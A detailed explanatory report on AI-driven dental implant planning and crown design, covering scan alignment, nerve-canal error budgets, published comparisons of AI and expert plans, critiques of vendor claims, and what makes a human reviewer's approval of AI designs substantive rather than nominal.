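A reviewer can catch many of these errors by scrolling through the CBCT slices with the labels drawn over them. The three-dimensional view is less useful because a misplaced canal label looks as convincing there as a correct one. A missed branch is harder to spot because nothing on the screen marks it. Where metal or movement has blurred the slice, the reviewer may not be able to find the canal either and then needs a better scan.

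The next link is alignment with the intraoral scan. Relu's software makes a rough match with a neural network and refines it with a method called iterative closest point. For each point pᵢ on one surface, the software finds the nearest point qᵢ on the other. It then looks for the rotation R and the shift t that minimise

Σᵢ ‖R · pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

The software moves the surface, finds the nearest points again, and repeats until the match stops improving. The nearest point is not always the corresponding one, so a poor starting position can lead to a poor match. *Clinical Feasibility of AI‐Driven Automated Virtual Dental Implant Placement* (Elgarba, Fontenele and colleagues, 2025) cites an average error of about 0.2 mm from earlier tests of AI alignment.

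A small tilt between the scans causes a larger error at the tip of the implant than at the teeth. If the scans line up at the crowns but one is rotated by 1°, a point 20 mm deeper is off by about 0.35 mm. Rahman and colleagues call for checking the tooth outlines slice by slice, which will usually reveal a poor match. A tilt is easier to find if the check includes teeth at both ends of the arch.

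### The implant plan

The software next generates a virtual tooth, which dentists often call a wax-up. Relu's platform first brings the upper and lower jaws together in their closed position, then fills the gap. If the virtual tooth leans too far forward, the planned implant will also be too far forward. Reviewers can judge this error well on screen by comparing the tooth with its neighbours and with the matching tooth on the other side. How the gum will look around the finished crown is harder to judge, and Dawood and colleagues want future models to take soft tissue into account.

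Relu's software places the implant using trained models and distance rules. It aims for at least 2 mm from the nerve canal, 1.5 mm from neighbouring teeth, 3 mm from other implants and 2 mm of bone on the lip side. It sets the implant's angle as a compromise between the virtual tooth and the teeth beside it. In the study of front teeth, the bone distances were targets that a plan could miss.

Software can display these distances to a fraction of a millimetre, but it measures them on its own map of the anatomy. If the real canal lies 0.5 mm above its label, a displayed clearance of 2.0 mm is really 1.5 mm. Automatic warnings have the same limitation. According to Innolitics, ImplaStation, another planning program, warns when an implant comes too close to a nerve or another implant. It cannot warn about a nerve branch that nobody has traced. A reviewer can easily see a missed target for bone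 thickness in cross-section, but has to look at the grey image under the map to find an error in the map itself.

The software takes the implant from a digital library that holds the manufacturer's dimensions. According to Innolitics, exoplan's libraries carry a digital signature that lets the program detect any later change and report it to the user. The signature does not prove that the surgeon will use the same implant. In the hospital cases that Elgarba and colleagues studied, surgeons had placed implants from several brands, while the AI planned with a model from a different manufacturer. A reviewer has to compare the implant name and size in the plan with those on the package.

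### The guide and the drilling instructions

The drill stops at the top of the sleeve, so a sleeve that sits 2 mm lower than the drilling instructions assume makes the hole 2 mm too deep. A 2 mm difference may look normal in the three-dimensional view, so the reviewer has to compare the sleeve height in the guide file with the height in the instructions. ImplaStation warns when a sleeve collides with another sleeve or with the scanned surface, but not about this mismatch.

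The on-screen plan does not show all the play in the sleeve. Hijazi Muwaquet, Gómez-Adrián and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accuracy of Metallic-Sleeved Versus Sleeve-Free Surgical Guides in Static Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery* that small gaps between the guide, the metal sleeve, the drill adaptor and the drill add up. In their meta-analysis, guides without a metal sleeve were more accurate by an average of 0.61° in angle and 0.27 mm at the implant tip. Ten of the eleven studies took place in the laboratory, and results varied between systems, so the advantage may not appear in every clinic.

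Software makes the body of the guide by copying the surface of the teeth, leaving a small gap for fit, and adding thickness. Dawood and colleagues used a gap of 0.15 mm and a thickness of 2.3 mm. The guide may not seat fully if the gap is too small, and it may rock if the gap is too large. A reviewer can see on screen how many teeth the guide covers, where the windows are, and whether any part looks thin, but cannot tell whether the printed guide will warp.

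In Relu's workflow, the software chose the sleeve and generated the guide without human input. Dawood and colleagues found that the median area of contact between the guide and the scanned teeth was 512 mm² for AI guides and 526 mm² for expert-designed guides, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They made this comparison on virtual models and did not print the guides or try them on patients.

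The drilling instructions list the drills in order, with the diameter, length and adaptor for each. The instructions may belong to an earlier version of the plan or be written for a different sleeve. Such an error isn't visible in the model of the implant and guide, but a reviewer can find it by comparing the implant size, sleeve height and drill lengths in the instructions with those in the plan.

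### Comparisons with human planners

Most tests of automated planning compare the software's proposal with an expert's plan for the same patient. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Intelligence in Presurgical Implant Planning* (2025) is a preclinical validation on 50 pairs of scans, with three implant specialists judging the plans. *Acceptability, deviation, and efficiency of automated artificial intelligence–based implant planning methods* compares a human planner with two automated methods, one working directly from the CBCT image and the other from a segmented version of it. Three prosthodontists, specialists in replacing teeth, scored each plan on 12 surgical and prosthetic criteria.

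| Study | Patients or cases | AI plans compared with expert plans | Planning time, AI / expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Intelligence in Presurgical Implant Planning* | 50, one lower back tooth missing | Specialists found about 89% of AI plans and 93% of expert plans acceptable | 187 s / 406 s |
| Elgarba and colleagues | 32, one lower back tooth missing | Implant tips a median of 0.9 mm apart | 36 s / 373 s |
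| *Acceptability, deviation, and efficiency of automated artificial intelligence–based implant planning methods* | 32, a single gap | Segmentation-based method similar on most criteria; image-based method scored lower | 8.9 min and 3.6 min / 14.1 min |
| Dawood and colleagues | 35, one upper front tooth missing | Implant tips an average of 1.24 mm apart | 246 s / 420 s |

In the 50-case validation, the specialists rejected roughly one AI plan in nine, compared with one expert plan in fourteen. According to Dental Tribune's *artificial intelligence matches human experts in dental implant planning*, all the patients had enough bone and high-quality images, so these were favourable cases. The specialists also could not identify the planning method in 58% of the AI cases. This shows that the AI plans resembled human plans, but it does not establish that they were safe.

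The comparison of two automated methods found large differences. The image-based method was the fastest but got the lowest scores, and its implants were further from the human plan than the segmentation-based method's. Even the segmentation-based method differed from the human planner on two criteria, both related to implant depth. A practice therefore can't assume that evidence for one automated planner applies to another.

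Dawood and colleagues compared implant plans from Relu's software with a prosthodontist's plans for the same cases, in a registry-based cohort study of hospital records from 2016 to 2025. They chose patients with at least 6 mm of bone width and 12 mm of height, and excluded poor scans. One operator ran the software, the prosthodontist planned in Atomica, and a second expert reviewed the prosthodontist's plans. The two plans were an average of 0.96 mm apart at the top of the implant. At the tip, the gap reached or exceeded the study's 2 mm limit in 5 of 35 cases (14.3%), and the largest gap was 3.1 mm.

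That limit comes largely from research on guided surgery, which measures how far an implant ends up from its planned position. Dawood and colleagues measured the distance between two plans before any drilling, so surgical error would add to that distance. Some of the distance also comes from variation in the human plans, because experts do not plan the same case identically twice.

The median thickness of bone on the lip side was 2.0 mm, the target, in both the AI and expert plans. About a quarter of the AI plans had 1.4 mm or less, while about a quarter of the expert plans had 1.7 mm or less. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 35 patients the study could have missed a real one. For a reviewer, the thin cases are more useful than the median because they still need a decision about moving the implant or adding bone.

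Dawood and colleagues also report correlations above 0.9 between the coordinates of the two sets of plans. Correlation depends on how large the disagreement between planners is compared with the spread between patients. Implant sites in different patients can be centimetres apart in the scan's coordinates, so a 2 mm disagreement barely lowers the correlation. In another test, they found no difference in average position, but an implant 2 mm too far left and another 2 mm too far right would cancel out in that average.

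Elgarba and colleagues also compared both sets of plans with the implants that surgeons had placed. The tips of the AI-planned implants were a median of 2.0 mm from those of the placed implants, compared with 1.8 mm for the expert plans. The surgeons had worked freehand, so much of this distance probably arose during surgery. *Automating virtual dental implant planning*, a similar study of 32 single-tooth cases, also found no significant difference in position between AI plans, expert plans and placed implants.

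The lower-jaw study provides little evidence about patients with a nerve close to the implant. The AI-planned implants were a median of 6.1 mm from the canal, so the 2 mm rule rarely had much effect. Elgarba and colleagues measured that distance from the AI's tracing of the canal, and Dawood and colleagues measured bone thickness on an AI-segmented jaw. If the software had mapped the anatomy wrongly, these measurements would have contained the same error and the plan could still have looked safe.

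The 50-case validation and the studies by Elgarba and Dawood share several authors and test the same company's platform. The Elgarba and Dawood teams declare no conflicts of interest, but studies by independent groups using other scanners would provide stronger evidence. None of the three studies measured how often a clinician reviewing an AI plan would find its errors, and the planning times exclude any later check by the surgeon.

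### Perfect repeatability and accuracy

In three of these studies, Relu's software planned some cases twice and put the implant in exactly the same place both times. Dawood and colleagues repeated the planning for a fifth of their cases after two weeks. The AI's implant positions did not change, while the expert's second plans differed from the first by a median of 0.7 mm.

Repeatability measures the scatter between attempts, while accuracy depends on how far they are from the right position. The two are related by a standard formula:

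average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average attempt and the right position, and variance measures the scatter around that average. If software always places an implant 1.2 mm too deep, its bias is 1.2 mm and its variance is zero. An expert whose attempts scatter around the right depth with a standard deviation of 0.7 mm is less repeatable but more accurate.

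The software processed the same scans both times, so a program with no random step should produce identical results. Scanning the same patient twice and comparing the plans would be a harder test, because differences in head position, movement or image quality could change the map.

Perfect repeatability also removes a useful warning. When two experts disagree about a case, they have a reason to look again. Because the software always produces the same plan from the same scans, a second run gives the reviewer no new information and should not increase anyone's confidence in the plan.

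### How far the implant ends up from the plan

*Freehand vs. computer-aided implant surgery* (Werny, Frank and colleagues, 2025) combined clinical studies that compared planned and final implant positions. The average distance between the two at the implant tip was 2.22 mm for freehand surgery, 1.43 mm when a guide directed only the first drill, and 0.88 mm for fully guided surgery. The last figure comes from a selected group of studies, and the average across all the studies of fully guided surgery with tooth-supported guides was 1.20 mm.

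These are averages, and many implants end up further from their planned position. In the least accurate study of fully guided surgery, the average deviation at the tip was 2.26 mm. *Methodologies for Assessing the Dimensional Accuracy of Computer-Guided Static Implant Surgery* lists individual trials with averages from 0.71 mm to 1.91 mm. Werny and colleagues recommend a safety margin of at least 2 mm, and up to 3.6 mm in complicated cases.

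Studies consistently find guided surgery more accurate than freehand surgery, but they agree less on which kind of guidance is best. Werny and colleagues found that printed guides were more accurate at the point where the implant enters the bone than dynamic navigation, in which cameras track the drill. *Accuracy of Freehand, Static, and Dynamic Computer‐Assisted Implant Placement* (Reiff, Kroeger and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between the two in clinical studies. For implants placed immediately after an extraction, *Accuracy of Static, Dynamic, and Robotic Guided Surgery in Immediate Implant Placement* found smaller errors in angle with navigation and with robots than with fully guided printed templates.

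### An error budget for the nerve canal

Suppose a plan leaves 2 mm between the implant tip and the nerve canal below it, but the software has drawn the canal 0.5 mm from its true position. The 0.5 mm error is hypothetical, though 12% of the cases in the canal study above had a larger one. For the error added during surgery, this example uses the average of 0.88 mm from Werny and colleagues.

If both errors bring the implant closer to the nerve, they add up:

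2 − (0.5 + 0.88) = 0.62 mm

If the errors are independent, they will sometimes partly cancel. The usual way to combine them is to add their squares and take the square root:

√(0.5² + 0.88²) = 1.01 mm

That leaves 0.99 mm. This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent, that each is as likely to point towards the nerve as away from it, and that the figures give their typical size in that direction. The result is a typical combined error, so some patients will have a larger one.

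The choice of surgical figure changes the answer considerably.

| Surgical error from Werny and colleagues | Distance left if both errors point towards the nerve | Distance left if the errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 mm (average depth error, fully guided) | 1.05 mm | 1.33 mm |
| 0.88 mm (average at the tip, fully guided) | 0.62 mm | 0.99 mm |
| 1.20 mm (average at the tip, all tooth-supported studies) | 0.30 mm | 0.70 mm |
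| 2.26 mm (highest average in a single study) | −0.76 mm | −0.31 mm |

A negative number means that the implant has entered the canal. The figures for the tip include sideways movement, so they overstate how far an average implant moves towards a nerve directly below. But the first column assumes the worst case only for the direction of the error, and an individual patient's error can be larger than any of these averages.

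It is also doubtful that the segmentation error is independent. If the software tends to draw the canal too low in a certain kind of scan, every such patient loses the same part of the safety margin, and the errors do not cancel. The simple sum is then the safer estimate.

The table leaves out a separate figure for alignment because the surgical figures may already contain it. When researchers compare the plan with a CBCT taken after surgery, the measured distance includes errors from alignment, printing, seating and drilling. It does not include errors in tracing the nerve canal, because researchers compare only the planned and actual implant positions. A 2 mm margin that allows only for surgical error therefore does not cover a tracing error. A reviewer can reduce this risk before printing by checking the traced canal on the scan slices around the planned implant tip.

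### 21D and the claim of 98% automation

21D, a British company, plans and supplies implants that replace all the teeth in a jaw. *The art of the possible* (2026) describes its founder, Rajesh Vijay, as a dentist who has focused on full-mouth implants for 27 years. According to DrBicuspid's *21D launches AI platform to plan full-arch implant cases*, the company's platform, ArchOS, produces a full treatment plan from a CBCT, an intraoral scan and a face scan. The company says this takes about 16 minutes. Vijay says he built ArchOS on data from nearly 8,000 of his own cases.

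Two of the company's promotional articles, TechTalks' *Vertical integration as AI infrastructure* and Dentaltown's *How 21D's AI Implant System Is Changing Full-Arch Patient Marketing*, describe about 98% of the workflow as automated. According to TechTalks, this covers everything from alignment to the finished guide, and the remaining 2% is the surgery.

It is unclear what the 98% is a share of. DrBicuspid reports about three hours for the surgery, so 16 minutes of planning would be only 8% of the combined time. TechTalks lists six automated tasks and one manual one, so the automated share of tasks would be 86%. Either way, the share of work that is automated doesn't measure how many plans are correct.

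TechTalks also gives the system's accuracy as 0.1 mm, compared with 1 to 2 mm for conventional planning. The 0.1 mm figure describes how finely the software specifies an implant's position, while 1 to 2 mm is a typical distance between an implant's planned position and its actual position in the patient. The article gives CBCT voxel sizes of 0.1 to 0.4 mm, so the software may specify positions more finely than the scan shows the anatomy. TechTalks cites no clinical trial, accuracy study or regulatory clearance for the system.

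The accounts also disagree about human review. Dentaltown writes that no technician reviews the case. TechTalks first says that the surgeon's role starts at the operation, then says that the surgeon reviews the plan. If that review happens on the day of surgery, the guides, implants and teeth have already been made, and a surgeon who found the nerve canal marked in the wrong place would have to postpone the operation or work without the guide. DrBicuspid reports that this kit takes about three weeks to deliver, although Dentaltown claims that a case can go from imaging to surgery in a single morning.

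## What makes a design clinically acceptable

To accept or reject a crown design, a reviewer has to compare it with something. Researchers have used five standards.

| Standard | How researchers apply it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to a technician's design | Measure the distance between the two surfaces | The technician's own errors and habits |
| Resemblance to the natural tooth | Measure the distance to a scan of the tooth before damage or preparation | A small error in a critical place, such as one high cusp |
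| Expert rating | Ask dentists to score the design, usually on a screen | Anything the scoring form leaves out |
| Measured function | Measure the gap at the crown's edge, the contacts with other teeth, or the force that breaks the crown | How the crown performs in a mouth, if the test uses a model |
| Outcome in the patient | Count the crowns that dentists adjust, remake or lose over the years | The cause of a failure, which may be the preparation or the cement |

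A reviewer checking a finished design on screen can use only some of these references. There is usually no technician's design to compare it with, and few patients had the tooth scanned while it was sound. The reviewer therefore has to rely on their own judgement and on what the program can measure, such as the distance to the opposing tooth. Many published tests use references that this reviewer does not have.

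### Passing one standard and failing another

Hlaing, Çakmak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Driven Automated Design of Anterior and Posterior Crowns*, applied two of the standards to the same crowns. They prepared an upper first molar and an upper central incisor on each of five plastic teaching models with different bites, then scanned each model ten times. Dentbird and a conventional automatic workflow from 3Shape designed crowns from the scans, and nobody edited the results. Two dentists, who did not know which program had designed which crown, graded each crown from A (excellent) to E (needs replacing), with D meaning unsatisfactory but repairable.

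The 3Shape molars deviated from the original teeth by an average of 1.55 mm, compared with 1.76 mm for the Dentbird molars. Yet the dentists gave 40 of the 50 3Shape molars a D for form and all 50 Dentbird molars a B. The 3Shape program had often turned the crown by 180°, so the cheek side faced the tongue. A reversed molar still has roughly the right size and position, which probably explains how it can have a low average deviation.

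A reviewer who checked only the edges of the incisors would have missed errors in their form. On the model with gaps between the front teeth, all ten Dentbird incisors got an A for the fit of their edges but an E for form, because the software had widened the tooth to fill the gap and it no longer matched the incisor beside it.

A crown can also look well fitted even when the gaps at its edges are too wide. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the accuracy, occlusal contact and clinical applications of zirconia crowns*, made two crowns for each of three patients, one from an unedited AI design and one from an AI design that a technician had adjusted. The AI crowns seemed to fit well in photographs and X-rays, but the results table lists edge gaps of 332 to 376 µm, about three times the 120 µm limit that Liu and colleagues cite. The technician-adjusted crowns also exceeded the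 limit, with gaps of 276 to 341 µm. Liu and colleagues write elsewhere that the gaps were under 90 µm for both types, which contradicts the table. If the table is right, all six crowns exceeded the limit despite looking well fitted.

### Whether one correct design exists

Azernikov says that when Glidewell's technicians judged the same crowns, small groups agreed among themselves, but a larger number of technicians agreed with nobody. He adds that the same technician can perform differently at different times of day. He does not say how many technicians or crowns were involved, or what the technicians disagreed about.

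If the technicians disagreed about the depth of a groove, several of them could have been right, but some were wrong if they disagreed about whether a cusp would stop the patient from closing. The exercise therefore can't show whether each patient has a single correct crown. It is still a good reason not to treat one technician's design as the only correct one.

Liu and colleagues measured the same problem. One technician designed a crown for the same model tooth ten times, and the designs differed from one another by an average of 45 µm. Ten AI designs differed from one another by 13 µm and from the technician's by 30 µm. Because the technician's own designs varied by more than that, a 30 µm difference from a technician's crown on that tooth is no evidence that the AI crown is worse. *Assessment of Creativity Potential of a 3DGAN in Implant Crown Design* (2026) likewise describes the final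 shape of a crown as strongly dependent on the person operating the software.

There seems to be a range of acceptable designs for a crown, within a few firm limits. The edge has to meet the margin line, the patient has to be able to close normally, the crown has to touch the neighbouring teeth without blocking floss, and the material has to be thick enough not to break. Within those limits, technicians can reasonably prefer different shapes. A reviewer who reshapes the grooves to taste but doesn't check the margin line hasn't made the crown any safer.

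### Proposals that nobody edited

Hlaing and colleagues' grades show how much the quality of an unedited proposal can depend on the tooth and the bite. The table shows how many crowns out of ten had a form the dentists graded acceptable (A, B or C).

| Bite of the model | Dentbird incisors | 3Shape incisors | Dentbird molars | 3Shape molars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gaps between the front teeth | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
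| Deep overbite, upper front teeth tilted forward | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Deep overbite, upper front teeth tilted back, gap beside the molar | 2 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Lower front teeth biting in front of the upper | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Dentbird's molars were acceptable in every bite, but more of its incisors failed than passed on three of the five models. On the model in the last row, three of the ten Dentbird incisors had an unacceptable edge, so even that result is less reassuring than it looks.

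Both programs tended to close gaps. This was an advantage beside the molar, since a closed contact keeps food out and stops the teeth from drifting, but closing gaps between the front teeth spoiled their appearance.

Each group of ten came from repeated scans of one plastic tooth, so the table can't show how often such failures would occur among patients. It does show that proposals can vary widely between scans of the same tooth. On the model with a normal bite, the dentists' grades for the form of Dentbird's crowns ranged from B to E across ten scans of one incisor. A technician who gets a poor proposal may therefore get a better one by scanning again.

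In *Fit accuracy of complete crowns fabricated by generative artificial intelligence design*, Win, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested unedited designs in 62 patients who needed a crown on a back tooth. Each patient tried two printed temporary crowns on the same tooth. Dentbird drew the margin line and designed one crown automatically, and a technician with more than ten years' experience designed the other. The researchers scanned each crown in place before cementing either one.

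The researchers had decided in advance to call the two methods equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in gap size stayed within 15 µm. The gaps at the crown's edge met that test on three sides of the tooth. On the tongue side, the average gap was 60 µm for the AI crowns and 50 µm for the technician's, and the interval just reached the limit, so they could not claim equivalence there. The gaps inside the crown were equivalent on every surface.

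The bite clearly differed between the AI crowns and the technician's crowns. The cusps of the AI crowns were on average 149 µm from their intended contact with the opposing teeth, compared with 105 µm for the technician's. The 44 µm difference is about the thickness of the paper strips that, according to Liu and colleagues, technicians slide between the teeth to check contact. Win and colleagues consider both results clinically acceptable.

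These cases were also easier than many because the patients had healthy gums and the clinician kept the edge of each preparation above the gum, where a scanner can capture it. If a crown was too tight against its neighbours to seat fully, the clinicians adjusted its sides before the fit was measured. Win and colleagues limit their conclusion about fit to teeth with a well-defined margin.

In Liu and colleagues' study, the crowns' bite differed between a model and patients. On the model, the AI crowns left 1.8 times as much space under the opposing tooth as the technician's crowns did. In the three patients, the AI crowns were too high, overlapping the opposing tooth by 141 to 357 µm. The technician's crowns were also unreliable in the patients, ranging from an overlap of 185 µm to a gap of 135 µm. Liu and colleagues suggest that natural teeth shift over time in ways that a standard model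 does not reproduce. Three patients are too few to estimate how often the bite differs between model and patient, but a good bite on a plastic model is weak evidence that a crown will have a good bite in a patient.

### CrownGen with a technician's finishing work

Bae and colleagues tested CrownGen on real restorations by comparing finished designs for 26 cases from 23 patients. Half of the cases were crowns on implants. Three experienced technicians designed one set of crowns from a standard library. For the other set, a technician with six months' experience finished CrownGen's proposals by marking the margin line, adapting the lower part of the crown to it, and smoothing the surface. All the technicians used exocad's design program.

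Two dentists then scored the designs on a screen, from 1 (needs a complete redesign) to 3 (ready to manufacture with little or no adjustment). They rated occlusion, contact with the neighbouring teeth, alignment with the dental arch, and overall form. Each dentist saw the two versions of each crown in sessions two weeks apart.

| | CrownGen and a junior technician | Experienced technicians |
|---|---|---|
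| Average design time | 740 s | 900 s |
| Top scores | 198 of 208 (95.2%) | 196 of 208 (94.2%) |
| Average score, from 1 to 3 | 2.938 | 2.928 |

Generating the crown took only about 85 of the 740 seconds, and much of the rest was probably the technician's work. The saving of 160 seconds, or 18%, is useful to a laboratory, but the proposals may still have needed attention.

Bae and colleagues tested whether the CrownGen workflow was non-inferior, meaning not meaningfully worse. Before the analysis, they set the largest acceptable drop in the average score at 0.10 points. A drop of that size would occur, for example, if one crown in twenty fell from the top score to the bottom on every criterion. They would claim non-inferiority only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lay above −0.10. The actual difference was +0.01, and the lower end of the interval, calculated from the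 spread they report, is about −0.01, so the workflow met the criterion by a wide margin.

The scores measure the combined work of the software and the technician, because nobody scored the raw proposals. A poor proposal that the technician corrected would receive the same 3 as a good one that needed no changes. The study also had no group in which the junior technician worked without CrownGen or the experienced technicians worked with it. It shows that a junior technician using the software matched experienced technicians working without it on this scale, but not how much the software contributed.

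The scoring form does not cover the fit of the crown's edge, the fit inside the crown or the thickness of the material. For back teeth, the occlusion score depends on whether the cusps land in the right place but not on whether they are too high, so a molar 0.2 mm too high could get full marks. Nobody manufactured the crowns for the study or tried them in a patient, so a high spot would not have been found that way either.

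The two dentists gave the same score 89.4% of the time, which Bae and colleagues call excellent agreement, but almost every score was a 3, so the dentists would often have agreed by chance. Only 22 of the 416 scores were lower, and the dentists disagreed in 22 of the 208 comparisons, so they never both marked down the same feature of the same crown. Kendall's W, a measure of how well rankings match, was 0.474, and two dentists with unrelated rankings would be expected to get about 0.5. The ratings support the claim that most designs looked good, but they are of little use for identifying the bad ones.

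### The Regensburg comparison

*Influence of digital crown design software* (Broll, Hahnel and colleagues, 2025; *Dental Materials*, January 2026 issue) compared five groups of crown designs for a single plastic lower molar. The groups were a standard library design in exocad, an exocad design that a technician had refined, a design based on the original tooth, and AI designs from 3Shape Automate and Dentbird. The team, from Regensburg in Germany, milled the crowns, measured the gap at the edge, artificially aged the crowns, and then broke them.

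The technician's designs were closest in shape to the original tooth. The AI crowns were comparable to the technician's in function and in the force needed to break them, and the gaps at the crown edge were similar in all five groups. No group's crowns touched all the relevant opposing teeth, mainly because of errors at one cusp on the tongue side.

The abstract ends by stressing that AI designs are comparable to technicians' designs, while Dental Tribune's summary stresses that fully automated workflows do not yet deliver the best occlusal detail and that technicians remain valuable. The missing contacts are weak support for Dental Tribune's conclusion, because the technician's crowns and even the designs based on the original tooth had missing contacts too.

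The technician's work made the crowns significantly stronger than exocad's standard library designs, which broke most easily. None of the five groups included AI designs edited by the technician. The study is good evidence that a technician can improve a library crown, but it doesn't show what the same technician would add to an AI design.

### Reviews and results over time

Alfaifi (2026), in *A Systematic Review of the Accuracy of Crowns Designed Using Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that AI-designed crowns fit acceptably and are comparable to other crowns, sometimes better. The review includes 12 studies, but four did not test AI. One of those four is the review's only randomised trial, which compared digital with conventional methods for making temporary crowns. Of the eight that tested AI, only the study by Win and colleagues took place in patients.

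The review is also unreliable about the bite. Its text lists Win and colleagues among the studies in which AI crowns had more accurate contacts, but they found larger discrepancies with AI crowns, as the review's summary table shows. Results from the other studies vary widely. Nagata and colleagues tested 20 crowns in a laboratory and found an average error on the chewing surface of 26 µm with AI and 276 µm with conventional software. Alfaifi did not combine the results statistically because the studies used such different methods.

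Summaries can also hide differences between products. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Computer-Aided Design (CAD)* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with two AI systems, 3Shape Automate and Dentbird, AI crowns had fewer heavy contacts than technicians' crowns. According to the counts in Alfaifi's review, this was true of only one system, which produced 2 heavy contacts, compared with 5 for the technicians and 22 for the other system. A clinician choosing software needs results for the specific product, preferably for the version on sale.

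Neither Alfaifi's review nor *Can artificial intelligence optimize treatment planning and outcome prediction* (Khaohoen, Yoda and colleagues, 2025) includes a trial comparing how long AI-designed and technician-designed crowns last, or how often dentists remake them. The six studies of crown design in the second review measured outcomes such as time, shape and fit. Its studies of survival used AI to predict whether implants would fail.

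Lerner (2020) comes closer because it also considered the survival and success of zirconia crowns on single implants. It concluded that AI seemed reliable for this work and called for further studies to confirm the results. But the AI was one part of a fully digital workflow, so a crown's survival would also depend on the scanning, the material and the implant parts.

Glidewell has data that could help. Azernikov writes that dentists return fewer crowns now than when technicians designed them manually, but he gives no rates. Scanners and milling machines may also have changed over the same period. Returns don't include crowns that a dentist grinds down in the patient's mouth and keeps, or crowns that fail years later from decay at the edge. A laboratory could learn more by randomly assigning similar cases to edited or unedited proposals, then recording adjustments and remakes.

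### What human editing adds

*Deep learning-designed implant-supported posterior crowns* (Cho, Çakmak and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of editing more directly than the other studies. It compared three implant crown designs on 20 models with missing back teeth: an unedited AI proposal, the AI proposal after a technician had improved it, and a technician's conventional design. The unedited proposals were the fastest to make. Editing brought the overall shape closer to the conventional design, as expected when a technician does the editing. With or without editing, the AI crowns were similar to the conventional ones in the height and slope of the cusps, the side contacts, and the angle at which the crown emerges from the gum. The exception was the number and strength of contacts with the opposing teeth.

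For an ordinary back tooth, editing probably helps most with the bite. Win et al. and Liu et al. also found larger bite errors in unedited crowns when they tested them in patients. A technician can correct an overlap on screen before the try-in while preserving the shape of the cusp.

The evidence for editing the edge of the crown depends more on whether the margin is visible. Automatic designs came close to an experienced technician's when the margin was above the gum and easy to see. These results do not extend to a margin hidden by blood or gum, which editing cannot recover from the scan.

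Designs for front teeth sometimes need more than small corrections. Cho, Choi and Yoon (2024) found that AI-designed front crowns had acceptable shape and appearance, but that small errors could disturb the way the front teeth guide the jaw as it slides forward. A technician can correct these errors at the design stage. A deep overbite or a gap can require a new shape, as all ten failures on Hlaing and colleagues' model with gaps suggest. If there is a gap, the right design also depends on whether the patient wants to keep it. If the patient wants it closed, the clinician may need to widen both neighbouring teeth so that they match. The scan doesn't show this preference, so the clinician has to record it on the order form before anyone can judge the design.

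## What separates substantive approval from nominal approval

A technician can correct a design only after noticing what is wrong with it. Design programs record an approval the same way whether the reviewer looked for ten minutes or ten seconds, so the record doesn't show whether the reviewer looked long enough to notice an error.

An approval is substantive if the person who gave it could have found a relevant error and acted on it. That takes relevant information, competence, time, a standard to judge by, and authority to reject the design without penalty. If any of these is missing, the approval is nominal, even if the design is sound.

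| Condition | For a crown | For an implant plan and its guide |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The scan with its margin, the opposing teeth, the clinician's order | The CBCT slices, the traced nerve canal, the planned crown, the drilling instructions |
| Competence | Can recognise a misplaced margin or a high cusp | Can read a CBCT and judge whether the plan suits the patient's bone |
| Time | Enough to follow the whole edge, check the contacts and fix what is wrong | Enough to scroll through the slices around each implant |
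| Standard | Limits for the edge, the contacts and the thickness of the material | Minimum distances from the nerve, the roots and the bone surface |
| Authority | Can redesign the crown or ask for a new scan without falling behind a quota | Can change or cancel the plan before anyone prints the guide |

These conditions adapt a more general account of human oversight by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that a person overseeing an AI system needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. In dental review, information, competence, time and a standard contribute to that knowledge, and authority gives the power to change the outcome. Penalties affect intentions, because a technician who falls further behind a quota with each rejection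 has a reason not to look for errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise holds that where management measures throughput, staff should face no career penalty for overriding a system.

Controlling one's own actions includes staying attentive. Reviewers can lose concentration even when all five conditions hold, so they can still miss an error when their approval is substantive.

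The same approval can be substantive for one error and nominal for another. A technician with a good scan can judge whether a cusp is too high, but can't tell whether the patient wants to keep a gap that the order form doesn't mention.

### Consent, payment, clicks and signatures

Glidewell's *5 Things You Should Know About Guided Implant Surgery* (2021) describes dentists who show patients their implant plans to help them decide whether to have surgery. A patient who agrees has consented to treatment, but most patients could not check where the nerve canal runs and reasonably assume that someone else has.

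Payment shows at most that the customer thought the design was worth the price, and a recorded click doesn't show that anyone checked it. Imagoworks' *Review Design* defines a "Confirmed" case as one in which the user has clicked the Confirmed button. Users of SprintRay's cloud design service can rotate the design, zoom in and request a revision, but can't download any files until they approve, according to the company's *How to Approve a Case*. A dentist who wanted to measure the crown in another program would have to approve it first.

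A legal sign-off helps settle who is responsible for the design. Materialise's *Platform software end-user license agreement*, which covers surgical guides in general, requires the user to validate each plan with a digital signature and calls that validation "final and binding". The signature would be the same whether the surgeon studied every slice or never opened the file. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

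### A technician reviewing 200 crowns a day

CrownAI generates Glidewell's designs without human involvement, and a technician then reviews each one. Azernikov writes that designers made 40 to 50 crowns a day with 3Shape's software when he joined the company, and that some now design up to 200. A designer who completes 200 crowns in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, compared with 9.6 to 12 minutes at the earlier rate.

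*Better Crowns with Artificial Intelligence* (Azernikov, 2025) describes the same change as a rise from about 50 crowns a day for the average technician in 2012 to more than 200 for the company's best technicians today. The second figure covers only the best technicians, so the typical technician may now have more than 2.4 minutes per crown. But the best technicians may have less than that for most crowns, because their day also includes corrections. If one crown in ten needed redesigning at the old rate of 9.6 minutes, those 20 crowns would take 192 minutes of an eight-hour day and leave 96 seconds for each of the other 180.

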